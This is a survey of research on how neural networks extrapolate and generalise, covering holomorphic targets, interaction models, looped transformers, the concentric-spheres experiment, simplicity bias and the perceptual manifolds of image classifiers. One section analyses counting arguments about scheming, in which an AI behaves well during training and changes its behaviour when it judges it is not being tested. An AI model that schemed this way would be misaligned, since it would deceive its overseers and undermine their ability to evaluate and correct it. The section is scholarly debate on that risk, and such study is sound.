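For other tasks the evidence is experimental. In one experiment, a graph network was trained to predict how objects move under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. It did poorly at masses and distances unlike those in training. It did better when each link also carried the other object's mass times its displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity adds no information, but it is Newton's law of gravitation up to a constant, so the network only had to learn a linear step.

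### Smooth functions of many variables

Researchers usually bound the error on a new distribution by the error on the training distribution plus a term for the distance between the two. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over a cube of side 1 and the new ones over a cube of side 1 + δ. Turning one distribution into the other moves each of the d coordinates by up to δ, so the distance grows in proportion to δ√d. For δ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, it is about 3.2. Adding a term that large makes the bound uninformative for a score between 0 and 1, and more examples don't reduce the term.

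Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, avoid this term by assuming that the target is holomorphic, meaning it has a derivative even when its inputs are complex numbers. For example, 1/(x + 3) is holomorphic everywhere except at x = −3. Exact values on an interval determine such a function wherever it stays holomorphic. This isn't enough in practice, because two holomorphic functions, such as sin x and its Taylor polynomial, can nearly agree on an interval and still separate outside it. Adcock and colleagues therefore also assume a limit on the target's size over a wider region of complex inputs, which limits how quickly two candidates can separate outside the data.

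The training inputs are spread evenly over a cube in which each variable runs from −1 to 1. There may be infinitely many variables. For each variable, Adcock and colleagues consider ellipses in the complex plane around this interval. An ellipse with parameter ρ crosses the real axis at ±(ρ + 1/ρ)/2. The target must be holomorphic, and no larger than 1, inside every combination of ellipses for which

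Σ_i b_i · [(ρ_i + 1/ρ_i)/2 − 1] ≤ ε.

The bracket is the distance by which an ellipse extends past the end of the interval. The number ε limits the total extension over all the variables, where each unit of extension in variable i adds b_i to the total. A small b_i means that the target stays well behaved far out along that variable.

The designer wants the learner to be right in a larger box, where variable i runs from −ω_i to ω_i. Let ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1), and let p be a number between 0 and 1. The main condition is

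Σ_i b_i · [ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) − 1] < ε.

The numbers b_i · ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) must also shrink fast enough for the sum of their p-th powers to be finite, in a slightly strengthened sense. The largest error anywhere in the box then falls as

(m / L)^(1 − 1/p),

where m is the number of examples and L is roughly (ln m)⁴. A smaller p gives a faster rate but makes both conditions stricter.

Suppose the box extends 10% past the data in every variable, so ω = 1.1, and take p = 1/2. Then ζ(1.1) is 1.558 and its cube is 3.78, so the b_i must add up to less than ε/2.78, or about 0.36ε. The error falls roughly as 1/m. With 100 variables, the box has almost 14,000 times the volume of the training cube, so nearly all of the box lies outside that cube.

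The assumption is strong. If the variables' weights add up to less than 0.36ε, it covers a distance of 2.78 in every variable at once. The target must therefore be well behaved out to 3.78 for the learner to extrapolate to 1.1. For the learner to reach ω = 2 at the same rate, the target must be well behaved out to about 52.

The logarithms also weaken the bound. For a million examples, (ln m)⁴ is about 36,000, and dividing by it leaves an effective sample size of only about 27. The power is close to the best possible, since no method can do much better for this class even inside the training cube.

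### What the "blessing of high dimensionality" costs

With a single variable, extrapolation is unstable. If two polynomials of degree n nearly agree on the interval, the gap between them can be up to about n·ζ(ω)^n times as large outside it. For ω = 1.1 and n = 20, that factor is about 140,000. A learner can limit the factor by raising the degree only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. The error outside the interval then falls as a power of the number of examples, whereas inside the interval it could fall exponentially.

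With infinitely many variables, the error inside the cube already falls only as a power. Adcock and colleagues prove that extrapolating to a box with equal sides preserves this power. For each k, they choose at most k polynomial terms so that small differences inside the cube grow by a factor of at most √k in the box. They call this a blessing of high dimensionality, but additional variables don't make a target easier to learn. The power stays the same because the b_i must shrink, so the target has to be increasingly smooth in the later variables.

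The box can even widen without limit from one variable to the next. Suppose b_i is a small enough constant times i^(−3), and variable i runs from −√i to √i. In the hundredth variable, the box then extends ten times as far as the training data. The error falls nearly as m^(−0.75), which is slower than the rate of nearly m^(−2) inside the cube.

Label noise also limits the accuracy that can be guaranteed. If every label may be wrong by up to χ, adding examples eventually makes the error bound worse, and the best bound for p = 1/2 is proportional to χ^(2/3). Ignoring constants, labels accurate to one part in a million give an error bound of about one part in 10,000.

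The method in the theorem would have to fit an impractical number of polynomials and keep the best. A second theorem covers tanh networks, but their hidden weights can take only preset values that make the network imitate those polynomials. Using either method also requires knowing the size of the box in advance.

In experiments, simpler methods did better than the theory predicts. For one function of 32 variables, the theory gives no guarantee beyond ω = 1.343, but the error of an adaptive polynomial method still fell at ω = 1.8. Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary tanh networks on a formula for an electronic circuit with six variables. The average error fell roughly as m^(−0.4) inside the cube and as m^(−0.19) for ω = 1.3. At these rates, reducing the error tenfold would take about 300 times as many examples inside the cube and about 180,000 times as many in the larger one.

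Many formulas and differential equations in science and engineering are holomorphic. For these targets, the assumption guarantees that the target is smooth and that later variables matter progressively less, and the examples are needed to determine the polynomial's coefficients. The examples aren't needed to determine which variables the target is smoothest in, because the method doesn't use the b_i.

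### New combinations of known factors

Testing each of 38 drugs alone at ten doses takes 380 experiments, but there are 10^38 ways to combine one dose of every drug. If the drugs' effects add, the 380 experiments determine the effect of every combination. But they can't reveal an interaction that depends on the product of two doses, because that product is zero whenever a patient takes only one of the drugs.

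Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, allow some interactions by assuming that the response Y has the form

Y = Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_k g_k(β_k · x + h_k(noise)).

Each f_j describes the separate effect of one factor. Each g_k is a curve applied to a weighted sum of several factors. Extrapolation is possible because the random noise enters before the curve is applied. For example, if two drugs have weights of 1 and doses between 0 and 1, the weighted sum can reach 2 when both are given but only 1 when one is given alone. Noise sometimes pushes the input to g_k past 1 even in a single-drug experiment, and the spread of the responses then shows how g_k continues beyond that point.

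If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it moves the argument from 1 to 2 or beyond in about 2% of experiments. If the standard deviation is 0.1, this happens about once in 10^23 experiments, so the learner has to rely on the assumed form of g instead. The theorem assumes that each g_k is a combination of exponentials and polynomials but not a polynomial alone, that different interactions involve different sets of factors, and that the noise enters the interactions in sufficiently different ways. Under these assumptions, the distributions of the single-factor responses determine the response distribution for every combination of factors within the tested ranges. The result is for unlimited data, so it doesn't give a number of examples. The neural networks that Šola and colleagues trained also don't enforce all of the theorem's assumptions.

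On one collection of cancer-drug experiments, a model trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements had a mean squared error of 1.05 on 358,560 measurements of drug pairs, in units where the training responses have a variance of 1. The error was 1.68 for a purely additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary network. On a second collection, the additive network had a lower error than the model, 0.73 against 0.82.

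They also used 39 runs, which changed one training setting at a time, to predict how well a small neural network would do when five settings changed together. Their method had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, but on the eighth its error was nearly twice that of the best method. A designer can't identify such a case from single-factor data, because the additive and interacting models may fit that data equally well.

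### Running the same step more times

Some rules extend to harder inputs by repeating the same step more times, as the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm does on a larger map. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run more loops after training than during it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, study a simplified version that receives the direct links between N points and whose task is to determine which pairs are connected by a chain of links.

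Let P be a matrix that spreads information from each point to its direct neighbours, and let E be the matrix whose entries are all 1/N. If the starting weights are suitably symmetric, training changes the output only through a single number γ. After t loops, the output is

E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

Each loop cubes the matrix of links, so three loops spread information across 27 links and six loops across 729. Training leaves γ slightly below its ideal value of 1, because the matrix still contains some error after the number of loops used in training, and shrinking that part of the output reduces the average squared error. Further loops raise γ to ever higher powers, until only E remains and every pair of points appears to be connected.

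Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on eight separate chains of four points. With six loops, it found every connection in two separate chains of 16 points. It missed connections with too few loops and produced false ones with too many. If training is perfect, their formula gives γ ≈ 0.99998 in this case. The factor in front of the link matrix falls from 0.99 after six loops to 0.22 after eleven. The theorem guarantees correct answers from six loops to ten.

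Nearly the whole algorithm is built in here, and the examples determine only one number, but a tiny error in that number limits how far the network can extrapolate. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range, but it can be much harder. From one starting point and with the same amount of computation, blocks trained with up to four loops reached the best value, while those trained with six or eight barely improved. The theory also assumes training on the full distribution instead of a finite sample.

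### Physical laws and exact rules

Physical laws often hold far outside the experiments that led to them. The equation y″ = −k²y, for example, describes every vibration of an ideal spring. A learner that assumes this form has to find only three numbers (k, the starting position and the starting speed) to determine the motion at all later times.

Dakhmouche and Gorji propose preferring functions that satisfy simple differential equations. Among linear equations with constant coefficients, sin x satisfies one of order two, while its degree-9 Taylor polynomial needs order ten, so this preference would favour the sine. The examples can't confirm the preference, and it would be wrong if the polynomial were the true function. Training itself can also produce a preference for simple functions, which has to be studied by experiment.

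One paper argues that networks extrapolate badly because their building blocks are too alike, and tests a sum of sigmoid networks of different depths. On a sine wave, the sum's mean squared error outside the data was 0.08, compared with 1.17 for a standard network. It did worse than the standard network on the tanh function, and its advantage on electricity data shrank from 23% to 1% as the forecasts got longer. A theorem in the paper implies that a sum of sigmoid networks still levels off to a constant, so the gain on the sine wave can't continue indefinitely.

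Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) take the stricter position, in *Exactness at Inference*, that a model can extrapolate only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A ReLU network meets this condition for a linear target but can only approximate a curve. When they fitted x² with a network of 12 hidden units, increasing the examples from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.40 to 0.05. The number of usable bends in its output rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing them better. These gains do not extend beyond the last bend, where the output continues in a straight line.

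Rocha and colleagues' condition makes sense for inputs arbitrarily far away, but it is too strict for a bounded region. The polynomials of Adcock and colleagues only approximate most holomorphic targets, yet their largest error in the wider box tends to zero. Rocha and colleagues argue more convincingly that the known remedies work because people supply the right structure. A person chose the sine and cosine inputs, put the minimum into the graph network and wrote Newton's law into its links.

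A learner with the right structure can also work out which distant answers its examples determine. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries from the training data. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to the same queries, and methods that measure uncertainty by distance from the data ranked those queries as the most uncertain.

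## Experiments on artificial tasks and on the functions networks prefer

In an artificial task, the experimenters choose the target function, so they know the right answer for every input and can search for errors that random test inputs would miss. They can also raise the input dimension and measure how many more examples a network needs.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two spheres a random point came from. The spheres have the same centre in a 500-dimensional space, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. A simple check of whether the point is more than 1.15 from the centre always gives the right answer. A learner that considered only thresholds on this distance could get every input right after seeing one labelled example from each sphere, by setting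 its threshold halfway between their distances.

Gilmer and colleagues' first network had two hidden layers of ReLU units and was trained on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. They then searched for errors by starting at a random point and moving it along its sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's loss. The point stayed on its sphere, so its correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

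A simpler network, whose units square their input, makes it possible to see what went wrong. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the input, it answers "outer sphere" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

The network is right on every input only if all 500 of the α's lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If an α is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts through the inner sphere along that axis, and if it is below 0.59, the ellipsoid extends past the outer sphere. With 50 million training points, all the α's were in this range. With one million, most were outside it, though the network still made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. The paper gives the number outside the range as 325 in one place, with an estimated error rate of 10^-20, and as 394 in another, with an estimated error rate of 10^-11.

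So many axes can be wrong because a random point's length is spread over all of them. The labels therefore constrain the average of the α's tightly but barely constrain the individual values. Suppose half the α's are 0.4 and half are 1.2, which makes every axis wrong. The sum is then close to 0.8 for nearly all points on the inner sphere and close to 1.35 for nearly all points on the outer one, with typical deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The network misclassifies fewer than one random point in 10^15, but for every axis it misclassifies the points at both ends on one of the two spheres.

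Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, with every α in the right range. As training continued, its average loss fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Dimension also mattered, since the same search found no errors in ReLU networks trained on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, though it could have missed some.

### From the error rate to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. If it errs on a share μ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

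z(μ) / √n,

where n is the input dimension and z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so at n = 500 the distance is at most about 0.10.

The proof finds how far away a set of errors of a given size can be. The distance is greatest when all the errors are in a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and most points are near its edge. Diochnos and colleagues relied on a similar effect for strings of bits. According to the formula, roughly doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

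In 60 networks with three architectures, trained on between 1,000 points and an unlimited supply, the measured distance was always close to this maximum. On the spheres, these networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, and could be made more robust only by reducing those rates further. This result doesn't carry over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the inputs at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3, so better training could in principle make it much more robust without lowering its error rate.

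The learner's inductive bias mattered as much as the number of examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that copying the label of the nearest training point fails on the outer sphere, because a new point there is about 1.84 from other outer points but only about 1.64 from inner ones. The paper also describes a feature, computed from the distances between points, that separates the spheres almost perfectly even under attack.

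*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on robustness and AI alignment, connects the experiment to a 2018 disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave odd errors that a powerful optimiser could find, and thought that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought that training a larger network on more data, including adversarial examples, would probably remove them. The results on the spheres partly support both views, because fifty million points were enough to make the quadratic network perfect but left errors in the ReLU network, whose architecture suits the task less well.

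### Tasks built in layers

The two-spheres rule is simple and smooth. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied a task that is neither simple nor smooth, called the Random Hierarchy Model. It imitates how a face in a picture consists of eyes and a mouth, and an eye consists of edges.

To generate an input, a program starts with one of n_c classes and picks one of m groups of s high-level features that can represent it. It then replaces each of those features with one of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The input has d = s^L features. Groups that represent the same higher-level feature are synonyms. The experimenters draw the rules for which groups represent which features at random, except that no group may represent two different features.

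Most of the structural assumptions that reduce the number of examples needed in theory don't hold here. In some versions every sequence of features is a possible input, so the inputs don't lie on a low-dimensional surface. Changing one feature can change the label, and the label depends on all d features. The remaining assumption, that the function is a composition of small steps, still holds.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more layers than the task has levels need about

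n_c · m^L

examples. Take eight classes, eight synonyms for each feature and groups of two. With three levels, the input has eight features, and the formula gives 4,096 examples out of 17 million possible inputs. With five levels, it has 32 features, and the formula gives 262,144 examples out of about 8 × 10^28. For these settings the count grows as d³, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

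The count is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given average accuracy. Cagnetta and colleagues call the task learned when the test error falls to a tenth of the error from guessing, so the threshold for eight classes is 8.75%. In the three-level case, a network at that threshold still mislabels about 1.5 million of the 17 million inputs, even though a table of 192 rules determines every label.

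Networks with only two layers did much worse, needing a fixed share of all possible inputs as training examples. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this only on inputs with four features, varying how many values a feature could take, so the exponential growth with d is an extrapolation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes the gap between deep and shallow networks as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments.

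The formula for deep networks comes from counting how often each pair of features appears in each class. Because the rules are random, a given pair is usually a little more common in some classes than in others. Synonyms have the same class frequencies because they stand for the same higher-level feature. A learner that could measure these frequencies could therefore recognise the synonyms, replace each pair with a single symbol, and halve the length of the input. Repeating this L times gives the class.

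Let v be the number of different features at each level. The class frequencies of different groups typically differ by a fraction of about √(mv/m^L). With P examples, the sampling error in each frequency is about √(n_c·mv/P), which equals the typical difference when P = n_c·m^L. In the three-level example, both are 35% at 4,096 examples. With more examples, the differences start to exceed the sampling error.

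Trained networks appear to use these correlations. Once networks had trained on roughly the predicted number of examples, swapping synonyms no longer changed the signals in their second and later layers. The experimenters also changed the rules so that every group was equally common in every class, which turns the task into a generalised version of parity. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. They also needed exponentially many examples when the training settings kept their internal features nearly fixed.

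Cagnetta and colleagues checked the formula against real data by applying it to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, it gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is about what modern networks need. But they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because those values seemed reasonable, and going from 5 to 15 synonyms alone raises the estimate by a factor of 27.

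### Which functions random weights produce

One way to measure a network's inductive bias without training data is to draw its weights at random many times and record which function it computes each time.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, drew random parameters for a small network and recorded which function each draw produced. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The r-th most common function made up about 1/(88.7r) of the draws, so the most common one made up about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

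To measure how complex a function is, they wrote out its 128 answers as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind many file formats. All the common functions had strings that compress well. A function's frequency was at most about

2^(−aK + b),

where K is its complexity and a and b are constants for the network. They found a similar relation when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, and in a larger network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Since the formula gives only an upper limit, it allows some simple functions to be rare.

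*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) shows that random networks favour functions whose answers tend to stay the same when a few input bits are flipped. It proves that for a very wide ReLU network with random weights and n input bits, the smallest number of flips that changes the answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)). If the flips are random, the number needed grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3. For 10,000 bits, that is an average of at least 13 well-chosen flips, or about 3,300 random ones. For a function chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions, the corresponding numbers are one and two.

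Such a network changes its answer slowly because each flip shifts its output by only about 2/√n of the output's typical size. Parity changes with every flip, so random networks almost never compute it, although a very short program can. "Simple" in this research therefore means insensitive to small changes, and a rule that people can state in one sentence may not be simple in this sense. The gap between 13 flips and 3,300 also shows that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial changes before it has seen any data.

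These experiments concern random weights, and training might choose differently. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent picks roughly evenly among the weights that fit all the examples. Under that assumption, they can improve on the formula for finite classes of functions by replacing the size of the class with the probability P that random weights fit all m examples. With confidence 1 − δ, the expected error ε then satisfies

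−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and δ is 0.01. If random weights produced every pattern of labels equally often, P would be 2^(−10,000), and the formula would allow an error of 50%, no better than guessing. If P is e^(−1,000), which is still tiny, the formula guarantees an error below 10%. The guarantee covers only the average error. It is weaker for complicated targets, and the small network did generalise worse on those.

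The preference for insensitive functions works against a designer whose target has a rare exception. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* analyses a network with 256 weights whose target is zero everywhere. The post criticises singular learning theory, which relates generalisation to the geometry of the best-fitting weights. It argues that at realistic amounts of data the volume of weights with low error matters more, and that so many weights give outputs close to zero that a network learns this target from very little data. A network trained on examples of wrong codes for the 30-bit lock would presumably also learn to output zero everywhere.

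More recent work has tested where the preference for simple functions helps. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace the preference to the ReLU and use an algorithm to search for a better replacement for each task. For image classification, the best replacements were almost identical to the ReLU and a close relative. They found functions that worked better, because they favoured more complex solutions, for data in tables, for predicting numerical values and for some algorithmic tasks. They also found such functions for tasks where a misleading shortcut fits the training data, because preferring simple functions can lead a network to learn the shortcut. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the preference plays different roles in different kinds of image task. It measures the preference by frequency,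 meaning how rapidly the output varies with the input, because older measures depended on carefully controlled datasets.

### How much the inductive bias has to supply

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, try to put a number on what a learner must contribute beyond its examples. They start with a very large set of possible functions and treat all of them as equally likely. The inductive bias that a task requires is then

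I = −log₂ P(the function generalises, given that it fits the training data).

If one in 1,024 of the functions that fit the data also generalises, the learner has to supply 10 bits.

The estimate for real tasks assumes that the inputs of each class lie on a sphere with intrinsic dimension q. The possible functions are all sums of waves on these spheres up to some maximum frequency, which depends on how much detail the task requires. For a maximum of 20, a circle has 41 such waves, an ordinary two-dimensional sphere has 400 and a five-dimensional sphere has about 60,000. When the maximum frequency is high compared with q, each added dimension multiplies the number of waves by a large factor, so the number grows exponentially with q.

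The learner has to get the coefficients of every wave right. One labelled example fixes only as many coefficients as there are classes, and each coefficient left open adds to the number of bits. The number of bits therefore grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension but falls only about linearly with the number of examples.

For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Boopathy and colleagues estimate about 10^41 bits. Increasing the number of training images by many orders of magnitude barely changes this figure, but it rose drastically when they added dimensions by letting images vary in directions that lead away from natural photographs. A classifier must handle such variation to be right near its training data.

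No network or training program contains anything like 10^41 bits. The figure is so large because the calculation treats every function in an enormous set as equally likely, whereas real networks produce some functions far more often than others. In the experiment with seven inputs, singling out one function takes 128 bits if all are equally likely, but about 6.5 bits are enough for the function that random weights produce most often. The measure also separates good models from bad ones only weakly. On ImageNet, it gives a linear classifier 84% as many bits as the best network tested. Boopathy and colleagues say their estimates aren't meant to be precise, and the measure is more useful for showing how difficulty grows with dimension.

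### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

Alignment researchers disagree about a similar argument that counts goals. Many goals could lead an AI system to behave well in training, and its designers intend only a few of them. Some researchers infer that training will probably produce an unintended goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in a report on scheming, where an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. He gives more weight to a looser version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless something about training prevents it.

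Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those 992 examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet the network generalised.

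Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that generalise badly. The experimenters rewarded a network for errors on a separate set of inputs and found weights that fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These weights were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't pick evenly among the functions that fit, and that counting goals is no more reliable than counting functions. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

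Defenders of counting, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, reply that the addition example counts the wrong things, because training adjusts weights and far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay gives the example of a network that can store one megabyte. If the network memorises its training data in a table that fills half of that space, the other half can contain anything. A short program that reproduces the same data leaves nearly the whole megabyte free, so vastly more networks contain the program than the table.

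This corrected count predicts that networks generalise, which agrees with the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues. But applying it to goals would require knowing how much of the weight space leads to each goal, and nobody has measured that. One defender in the discussion says the basic reasoning is sound but concedes there is no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that a "random goal" is ambiguous until someone specifies the process that produces it, and compares this to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If an equilateral triangle is drawn with its corners on a circle, the chance that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if "random" means two random endpoints, 1/2 if it means a random distance along a radius and 1/4 if it means a random midpoint. A reader of the post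 objects that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space. The post's author answers that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The author still grants that counting arguments provide some evidence. That seems right, because they show that something other than the examples has to favour the intended goal.

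A preference for simple functions may not favour the intended rule. Langosco and colleagues, cited by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training games was enough to correct this. Once some examples distinguished the two rules, the agent learned the intended one and not some stranger rule that also fit.

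Scheming is harder to correct in this way. A system that understands its training and aims to get through it would answer every example correctly, whatever its real goal. More examples of the same kind would then not distinguish it from a system with the intended goal, so inductive bias alone would determine which of the two training produces.

Belrose and Pope think this bias makes scheming less likely, because networks tend towards functions that change slowly, and a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that nobody is testing it. The results on random networks support this argument if the signs are only a few bits of the input. But if tests and real use differ in a large part of the input, a function can behave differently on the two and still count as simple.

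## Measurements on image classifiers

Researchers cannot measure the largest error of a real image classifier because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible photograph. They can still explore which images a network classifies as a cat and measure how far ordinary photographs are from the nearest image it misclassifies.

### The set of images a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently puts in one class, which they call its perceptual manifold for that class. For cats, it contains every image x with

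p(cat | x) > 0.9,

where p(cat | x) is the network's confidence, between 0 and 1, that x shows a cat.

To draw a sample from this set, they start with an image whose 3,072 numbers are each random between 0 and 1. They change the image in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat", reset any number outside the range 0 to 1, and repeat until the confidence passes 90%.

They use up to a million such images to estimate the set's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio is based on the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

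(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio drops to 3.6.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ^(−d). In two dimensions, half of the samples have a second neighbour at least 1.41 times as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions, that ratio falls to 1.035. When d is large, the estimate is too low unless the number of samples is exponential in d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

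The first network examined, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, labelled 94.78% of test images correctly, but none of them under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Its sets had a participation ratio of about 3,060, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two estimates were about 10 and 20.

| Network | Numbers per image | Participation ratio of its sets | Participation ratio of photographs |
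|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6 against captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", compared with the score of about 0.3 that real photographs usually get against a vague description. The images they found looked like noise. The estimated dimension was about the same when the caption was a string of random letters.

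Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They call this exponential misalignment and propose it as the cause of adversarial examples.

### The distance from a random image to the set

If a set extends in nearly every direction, most images should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simplified set, a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The ellipsoid's centre c and the starting image x are both random points in the unit cube. Each coordinate of x and c has a variance of 1/12, so the square of each coordinate of x − c averages 1/6.

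The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions. To reach it, x must cover the whole difference in those directions, which adds (D − d)/6 to the squared distance on average. In the other d directions, x is about √(d/6) from the centre. If the ellipsoid's typical radius R is smaller than that, x must also cover the gap. Together,

mean squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509, nearly the 512 between two random images. As d approaches D, the first term vanishes. For full-dimensional ellipsoids with half-axes between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives only 11 here because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores its narrow directions.

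Even a squared distance of 11 is large for an adversarial attack. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 moves it by a squared distance of only 3.0. The simplified model therefore shows that distance falls as dimension rises, but it doesn't explain why standard networks fail after such small changes.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, which publicly ranks networks by robust accuracy, their accuracy under a standard group of attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower estimated dimension, and the search had to move farther from the noise to reach those sets. The squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

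The participation ratio also varied between classes. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the search turned noise into a recognisable horse, dog and deer. The sets these came from had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, which were among the lowest. In nearly all other cases the samples still looked like noise.

### What the dimension estimates leave open

For standard networks, the participation ratio mostly reflects the noise from which the search begins. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, almost the same as the ratios for the standard networks. A tiny change to almost any noise image is enough to make a standard network confident that it is a cat, so the samples vary in as many directions as the noise did. This is a striking weakness in the networks, but the ratio depends on where the search starts. If it began with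 single-colour images, which vary in only three ways, the estimate for the same set could be close to 3.

Salvatore and colleagues use ordinary photographs to represent what people recognise as a cat. People also recognise cats in grainy pictures, in sketches and in the middle of a screen of static, and a collection of ordinary photographs contains few such images. The comparison is therefore between what a network accepts and a small part of what people accept, so the figures of 10 to 20 for people are too low by an unknown amount. A fairer test would start from noise and alter it until a person saw a cat.

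Strictly speaking, a network's set always has all 3,072 dimensions, because if the network's confidence at some image is above 90%, it stays above 90% after any sufficiently small change in any direction. The dimension estimates describe how the samples are spread out, which doesn't determine the set's volume. For example, halving the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball leaves its participation ratio unchanged but divides its volume by about 10^925. Networks may well accept exponentially more images than people do, but the dimension estimates alone don't prove it.

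The comparison across networks has a different problem because all 18 had to reach the same 90% confidence. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. Dividing a network's class scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence without changing any of its answers, but would also shrink its sets and move them farther from the noise. Part of the correlation could therefore come from differences in confidence.

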